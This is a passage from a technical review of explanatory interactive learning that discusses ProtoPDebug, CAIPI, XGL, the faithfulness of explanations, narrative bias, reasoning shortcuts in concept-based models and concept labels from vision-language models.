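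Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, explain why pixel masks are inefficient. A mask that separates a bird from its background in one photograph is useless for the next, where the bird is somewhere else. Larger networks therefore need many masks before they improve, and a user would have to draw more in every round. Teso co-wrote the paper, so this criticism also comes from within the XIL literature.

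Schramowski and colleagues had already partly answered this by pointing out that users of XIL don't need to know all the right reasons in advance or mark up a whole dataset. They correct only the parts that are wrong in what the model shows them. This is an advantage over methods that need complete annotations before training starts. But users still have to read every explanation to find the faulty ones, and the workload ratings in Ghai's study suggest that reading alone takes effort. Most of the simulations did little to test the advantage, because they corrected every training image.

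A separate objection is that CAIPI accepts too few kinds of feedback. Users can tell it that a feature is irrelevant, but not that the model gives a relevant feature too much weight. Ghai and colleagues collected comments that show how much feedback this leaves out. Their participants wrote 258 comments on the explanations, and 142 of them contained usable feedback.

| What the comment was about | Number |
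|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing a feature, adding one or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
| Considering features in combination | 10 |
| The overall logic, or changes in the explanation over time | 11 |

CAIPI could use at most 28 of these comments, or one in five. The bar chart probably encouraged people to comment on the length of the bars, and someone looking at a watermark on a photograph may only want to delete it. For tables of data, though, the mismatch is large. People also usually mentioned only one feature and seldom said how much its weight should change, so their comments would be hard to turn into a precise training signal.

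Richer feedback may not produce better models. Ghai and colleagues report that some earlier studies found that feedback on features improved accuracy and others did not, though it usually took fewer actions than labelling to reach a similar result. Users also risk concentrating on a few features and fitting the model too closely to the cases in front of them. The hockey and baseball study by Kulesza and colleagues had equally ambiguous results.

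Yan and colleagues kept the XIL loop but changed what the user has to mark. Their program clusters a network's Grad-CAM maps, and a person gives each cluster a name such as "dark corners" or "rulers" instead of marking each image. Between 20 and 70 example images are enough to teach the program a concept. The user then lists the concepts that the model should ignore, and the RRR loss penalises reliance on them. Each instruction applies to the whole dataset, like the "never use gray" rule.

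### Judging prototypes instead of drawing masks

Bontempelli and colleagues proposed ProtoPDebug, a method that lets a person correct a model just by judging a small patch of an image. It works with part-prototype networks (ProtoPNets), concept-based models that classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. A ProtoPNet might recognise a bird because one region resembles the wing of a bird in a training image.

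The network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It also stores a few prototypes for each class, which are vectors of the same kind. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and a region, the prototype's activation there is

$$\text{act} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The activation is high when the two are close and falls towards zero as they move apart. The network takes each prototype's highest activation anywhere in the image, and a weighted sum of these values gives the score for each class. During training, it regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real training image of that class, so a person can look at what the prototype stands for.

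A confounder can affect the prediction only if some prototype responds to it. The user therefore has a short list to check. For each prototype, ProtoPDebug shows the training images that activate it most and highlights the region responsible. The user marks the region as a confounder, marks it as worth keeping, or does neither. The program cuts out the marked regions and adds them to a set of forbidden patches $\mathcal{F}_y$ or valid patches $\mathcal{V}_y$ for the class $y$. It then fine-tunes the network with two extra terms, where $\mathcal{P}^y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$ and $v$ is the number of classes:

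$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\,f\in\mathcal{F}_y}\text{act}(p,f) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\,g\in\mathcal{V}_y}\text{act}(p,g)$$

The forgetting term lowers the strongest response to a forbidden patch in each class, and the remembering term raises the weakest response to a valid patch. The forbidden patches stay in the set, so the network can't easily return to the same confounder in a later round. The user can forbid a patch for every class, such as a watermark, or for only one class, such as snow, which is reasonable evidence for winter but not for wolves.

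In a first test, which involved no people, Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares into the training photographs of three of five bird species and left them out of the test photographs. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes for responding to pixels outside a mask, did no better than an uncorrected network when given three masks. Even with a mask for every training image, it did worse than the network trained on clean photographs. The test suits ProtoPDebug because a square of fixed size and colour looks the same in every photograph.

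#### The experiment with laypeople

The revised version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, adds an experiment with real users. The confounders this time were natural, such as sky, sea and branches. In each round, ten new people from the online platform Prolific looked at highlighted patches and decided whether each covered part of a bird or only background. A patch counted as a confounder if at least eight of the ten chose background.

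Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time. Each round had 50 images (five species, two prototypes per species and five images per prototype), so it took each person about five minutes. After two rounds of corrections, the participants accepted every prototype.

| Species (number in the dataset) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
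| 6 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Two species account for most of the gain. The prototypes' attribution maps also became more concentrated on the birds. Bontempelli and colleagues report that the maps' precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but the 0.68 averages only one of the two prototypes for each species. With all ten prototypes included, precision rose from 0.72 to 0.90.

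This study is much better evidence than any simulation of the effort corrections require, because ordinary people supplied them quickly and improved the model. But the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers chose the five species whose backgrounds misled the network most, and telling a bird from the sky takes no expertise. Nobody timed people drawing masks for the same task, so it is unknown how much time was saved.

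In a harder test, the network had to distinguish chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from those of people with no disease. Networks trained on these images often rely on written annotations or on traces of how the hospital took them. Corrections raised the F1 score on images from other sources from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still poor for diagnosis. This time the researchers gave the feedback themselves, citing the high agreement in the bird experiment. That is a weak reason, because agreement about birds is little evidence that people would agree on which part of a lung X-ray is a legitimate clue.

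#### Prototypes that mix two concepts

ProtoPDebug relies on users being able to tell what a prototype stands for, which is difficult if the prototype responds to a beak in some photographs and a wing in others. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which Teso also co-wrote, presents YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split such prototypes and remove unwanted ones by giving yes-or-no labels. The aim is to make the explanations easier for each user to follow, even when the model has no confounder to unlearn.

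The request is small, but it gives the user a second task besides finding wrong reasons. The current version can separate only two concepts at a time, so a prototype that mixes three or more would need several rounds of splitting. How much of this adjustment people need in a field such as medical imaging is still unknown.

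## Whether explanations show what a model has learned

According to Schramowski and colleagues, XIL depends on being able to compute faithful explanations, which reflect what the model computes, and on users giving sound feedback on them. If an explanation is unfaithful, the fault that a user corrects may exist only in the explanation. Teso and colleagues call it deceptive to ask for such a correction, and wasteful because the model learns nothing from the answer.

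Teso has worked on three ways that explanations can mislead. First, the map of a horse photo may highlight the horse when the network used the source tag. Second, a series of maps may all be accurate but come only from photos that the network handles well, so the user overrates the network. Third, an explanation may give "horse" as the reason when the part of the model labelled "horse" responds to grass.

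### Explanations that misreport a prediction

LIME is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned because it learns from randomly altered copies of an input, so two runs on the same image can highlight different patches. Combining several runs gives a steadier result but takes longer, and even a steady result is wrong if no simple linear model fits the network well near that image. Gradient methods avoid the sampling, but Teso and colleagues note that some ignore information in a network's top layers. In the decoy experiments, different explainers gave conflicting results about whether the same corrected network still used the decoy patch.

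*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) extends the criticism to most attribution methods, which "only loosely reflect" how a model reaches its predictions. It proposes a network that computes each prediction as a weighted sum of features, so the weights in that sum also serve as the explanation.

In 2019, Teso, in *CALIMOCHO*, had already built a XIL method on a similar idea. It uses self-explainable neural networks, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018. Such a network computes the score of a class as

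$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\,c_j(x)$$

where $c_j(x)$ is how strongly concept *j* is present in the input $x$, and $w_j(x)$ is how much it counts towards the class. An ordinary linear model uses the same weights for every input, while this one computes new weights each time. Suppose a bird photo has 0.9 for "wings" with a weight of 2, and 0.5 for "sky" with a weight of 3. Wings then add 1.8 to the score and sky adds 1.5. A user can object to the sky, and training lowers its weight. Teso added a ranking loss meant to cope with corrections that are incomplete or not quite right.

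This answers the objection to LIME because it needs no second model to approximate the first, and the same input always gets the same explanation. Unlike CAIPI, however, the method does not work with every classifier. The explanation is also exact only about the final sum. A black box still computes the concepts and weights, and Teso and colleagues point out that the method assumes the concepts are given and fixed. If "sky" actually responds to the colour blue, the user will misunderstand the explanation even though the sum is correct.

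Teso described his experiments as preliminary. They used the small synthetic images on which Ross and colleagues had trained networks with two competing rules. The relevant pixels in those images are known in advance, so the experiments provide little evidence about photographs, for which the network would first have to learn usable concepts.

#### Self-explaining graph networks

Teso returned to the question in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025), an ICLR paper with Steve Azzolin, Antonio Longa and Andrea Passerini. Graph neural networks (GNNs) process data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation is usually a subgraph, such as the part of the molecule that decided the prediction. Many self-explainable GNNs use one module to pick the subgraph and another to predict from it.

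Researchers measure how faithful a subgraph explanation is by changing the graph. The model's prediction should stay the same when they alter everything outside the subgraph, and change when they alter the subgraph itself. Azzolin and colleagues found that the existing metrics are not interchangeable. An explanation can score well on one and badly on another, so a claim that a method is faithful means little unless the metric is specified.

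They also proved that perfect faithfulness can be useless. Some ordinary graph networks are injective, meaning they always give different graphs different internal representations. Any part of the graph could then affect the output, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include all of it. The proof does not apply to networks with separate modules for selecting a subgraph and making the prediction, but those are not automatically faithful, because information from outside the subgraph can still reach the predicting module. A network may therefore pick out the right subgraph and still fail on new kinds of data. HINT had a similar weakness in the decoy tests, where attention to the clothes did not stop a network from using the patch.

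This result supports Teso's decision to build explanations into the model, but it also means that the design alone does not guarantee faithful explanations. A perfect metric would not solve this either, because users need explanations short enough to read. Teso and colleagues accept that this makes some unfaithfulness inevitable.

### Accurate explanations that oversell the model

In CAIPI, the model chooses which examples the user sees. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, showed how this can give the user a false impression of the model even if every explanation is faithful, a problem they called narrative bias.

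Their example is a flat map with 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points form 25 small clusters on a regular grid, with blue points everywhere else. A classifier trained on about ten examples has learned only a few of the clusters and labels the rest blue with high confidence. An active learner queries points whose labels are uncertain, and these lie around the clusters it has already learned. It soon classifies those points correctly, for good reasons, and the user concludes that it works. If it has learned five clusters, it misses about 80 of the 100 red points but still classifies about 92% of all points correctly.

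In a second paper, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, defined the bias as a difference:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T$$

Here $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's error on the example it shows in round *t*, and $R_T$ is its true average error after *T* rounds. A negative value means the model looks better than it is. Their experiments use F1 scores instead of errors, which reverses the sign, so a positive value there means overselling.

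#### Letting the user choose the examples

Their remedy, explanatory guided learning (XGL), has the user rather than the program pick the examples. After each round of training, the program summarises the whole classifier as a short list of rules, usually 5 to 30, extracted from a decision tree. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase, a blood measurement, is above 73. The user looks for a wrong rule and supplies a case that contradicts it. The program adds the case to the training set with its correct label, and the loop repeats.

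XGL drops the feature corrections that set CAIPI apart from active learning. The explanation guides the user's search, but the model learns only from labelled examples.

Popordanoska and colleagues ran XGL for 100 rounds on the red and blue points and on 15 real datasets. They also made a harder version of each real dataset by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters, which creates regions where the classifier is confident but wrong. A simulated user usually chose the worst rule and then an example that the classifier got wrong. The table gives some of the average F1 scores. In guided learning, the user picks examples without seeing any explanation.

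| Dataset | Better of two active learners | Guided learning | XGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue points | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Credit | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Phoneme | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Banknote | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Banknote, harder version | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Wine, harder version | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

XGL clearly beat its competitors on the points, which its developers had designed to expose the problem. On the real data, it was best or tied for best on 8 of the 15 original datasets and 7 of the 15 harder ones. Popordanoska and colleagues write that XGL matched or beat its competitors on all of them except a dataset of German credit records, where it had trouble. This overstates its performance, because XGL also did worse than at least one competitor on the phoneme dataset and the harder version of the banknote dataset.

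The scores for narrative bias need even more care. On the points, the active learner that picks uncertain examples scored +0.34 and XGL scored −0.69. But XGL's simulated user deliberately picks mistakes, so the model almost always fails on the chosen examples and the score is negative by design. XGL's score shows that the rules led to real mistakes, as Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge, but not that a person would form an accurate view of the model. Overselling was also minor on the unmodified real data. Both active learners had negative scores on 11 of the 15 datasets, probably because uncertain examples are harder than average, and neither scored above 0.09 on the other four. Narrative bias is a risk when a model has large blind spots, but these experiments do not show that it is common.

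The main drawback is the mental effort of reading and judging a summary of the entire model, which Popordanoska and colleagues concede is necessarily more demanding than a local explanation. They suggest showing the rules only occasionally, for example when new feedback has stopped changing the model, and using ordinary XIL otherwise. Less attentive simulated users, who often missed the worst rule, did not do much worse on two of the three datasets tested and did better on the third. However, no people took part, and simulated users never misunderstand a rule.

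Summaries also have a faithfulness problem, because the rules are a second model that approximates the first. Their agreement with the first model, measured by F1, usually stayed above 0.8. If $\rho$ is the largest error that summarising can introduce, an ideal teacher who sees only summaries can guarantee a final error of at most $2\rho$. The bound includes one $\rho$ for the gap between the classifier and its rules, and another for the gap between the correct classifier and its own rules. For example, if rules can disagree with their classifier on up to 10% of cases, the guarantee still allows up to 20% of predictions to be wrong.

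FIND, a tool for text classifiers that Teso and colleagues describe in their survey, summarises a model by drawing a word cloud for each of the network's internal features, using the whole training set. Users can then switch off features that are irrelevant to the task. This gives them the direct control they lose with XGL, but it relies on each feature having one recognisable meaning.

### Concepts that don't mean what they seem to

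Even a faithful attribution map cannot separate properties that occupy the same region of an image, which was the difficulty with the coloured digits. Teso and colleagues give the example of a red sports car, for which the map does not show whether the model responded to the car, its type or its colour. A concept-based model lists such properties separately.

Concepts make explanations more precise, but they can be wrong too. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Gray-box Models* (2021), which Teso wrote with the future developers of ProtoPDebug, distinguishes two kinds of fault. The model may recognise its concepts correctly but give them the wrong weight, for example by counting "red" as evidence for a sports car, in which case the weights need correcting. Or the concept called "red" may respond to shiny surfaces, in which case the concept itself needs correcting, for example with new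 labelled examples.

The order matters because a user can't sensibly say how much "red" should count before checking that the concept means red. Retraining can also change what a concept responds to, so an earlier correction of its weight may no longer apply. The paper proposes a loss meant to withstand such changes. It offers a plan for debugging but does not show that people can carry it out. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, by a different group, covers one part of the plan. Experts delete concepts that the model should not use, and the model then retrains. The experts still have to know what each concept stands for before deciding which to delete.

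#### A definition of a good concept

In *GlanceNets* (2022), Emanuele Marconato, Passerini and Teso gave a test for that by defining interpretability as alignment between a model's concepts and the properties that generated the data. A concept is aligned if it depends on only one real property and changes with it in a consistent direction. For example, the value of "red" should rise as a car gets redder and stay the same when the car gets bigger.

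To achieve alignment, GlanceNets are trained to reconstruct each image from its concepts, with concept labels for some of the training examples. They also try to detect inputs unlike the training data, for which the concepts may be meaningless. The definition of alignment makes the vague demand for understandable concepts measurable, but only if researchers know the true properties of each image, as they do for computer-drawn scenes but rarely for medical scans. In a 2023 follow-up, Marconato, Passerini and Teso required the model's concepts to match the user's own concepts instead of the properties of the data.

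#### Right answers from swapped concepts

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a model can predict correctly without learning the right concepts, even when people supply the correct rules. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

One example is a self-driving car. A network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule makes the car stop if the network detects either one. Training uses only the correct action for each scene, so the network could confuse pedestrians with red lights and vice versa, and the car would still stop when it should.

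| In the scene | The network's concepts | Correct action | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Every action is correct and follows the rule, so checking the actions against the rule does not reveal that the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights. The explanation "stopped for a red light" accurately describes the network's calculation but misreports what was on the street. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with another rule, for instance in an ambulance that may pass a red light if nobody is crossing. If a pedestrian is crossing while the light is green, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

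The swap is one of 26 possible shortcuts. The network can classify each of the three stopping scenes as any of the three combinations that lead to stopping, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, only one of which gets the concepts right too. Labels for pedestrians reduce the 27 to 4, because the network can then misclassify the light only when a pedestrian is present. Adding the ambulance's rule to the training also leaves 4 if the same scenes occur in emergencies. Removing the last three shortcuts requires labels for red lights too, or a network in which each concept can depend only on its own part of the scene.

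A user's corrections could supply the missing labels, but someone first has to notice that they are needed. *BEARS* (2024), by Marconato, Teso and others, makes shortcuts easier to find, though it does not remove them. It combines several networks that fit the training data in different ways, and the system becomes less confident in a concept when the networks disagree about it. This lower confidence helps identify which labels are most worth requesting.

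#### When a model must learn the intended concepts

Most concept-based models learn the rule along with the concepts instead of using one written by hand, which leaves more room for error. The driving network could turn its "pedestrian" concept into a general signal for "stop" and learn a rule that uses only that concept.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Samuele Bortolotti, Marconato, Teso and colleagues gave four conditions that together rule this out.

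- Each input must contain enough information to determine its true concepts.
- The true concepts must determine the label.
- When the model hesitates between two sets of concepts that lead to different labels, its prediction must not be as confident as it would be for the clearer of the two.
- No other combination of concepts and rule may fit all the training labels, apart from harmless renaming, in which the concepts change places or values and the rule changes to match.

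If all four conditions hold, a model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, up to that renaming. The last condition is the hardest to meet. It depends on which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, and checking it requires knowing the true concepts and rule. In the experiments, existing models often failed to learn the intended concepts even with several remedies at once.

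This answers the faithfulness criticism more precisely than a better explainer could, because it identifies what must be true of the data and the model before anyone can assume that a concept means what it appears to mean. It also shifts responsibility to whoever supplies the concept labels.

#### Concept labels from foundation models

Those labels are expensive, so several recent methods get them from vision-language models, which are large pre-trained models that connect images with text. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tested three such methods on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026). Teso was a joint senior author of the paper, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025.

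The team gave every method the concept vocabulary of the human annotations, so a poor choice of concepts could not explain the results. They then checked whether the learned concepts were accurate and whether they contained information they should not. In leakage, for example, a concept carries hidden information that helps predict the label. In one illustration using celebrity photographs, a model predicts "male" partly from its concept "young", which has come to encode the name of a basketball team.

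To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how closely their true values follow the label. They take the concepts that follow it least and train two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values and one from the model's values. Because these concepts are nearly irrelevant to the label, their true values should predict almost nothing about it. If the model's values predict it much better, they must contain extra information about the label.

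The labels from vision-language models sometimes differed noticeably from the human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many models predicted the right class from poor concepts, and task accuracy was only weakly related to concept quality. More accurate concepts were not reliably better on the other measures either. A developer who checks only the final predictions could therefore replace expert labels with automatic ones, see no loss in accuracy, and give misleading explanations to the user who is supposed to correct them.
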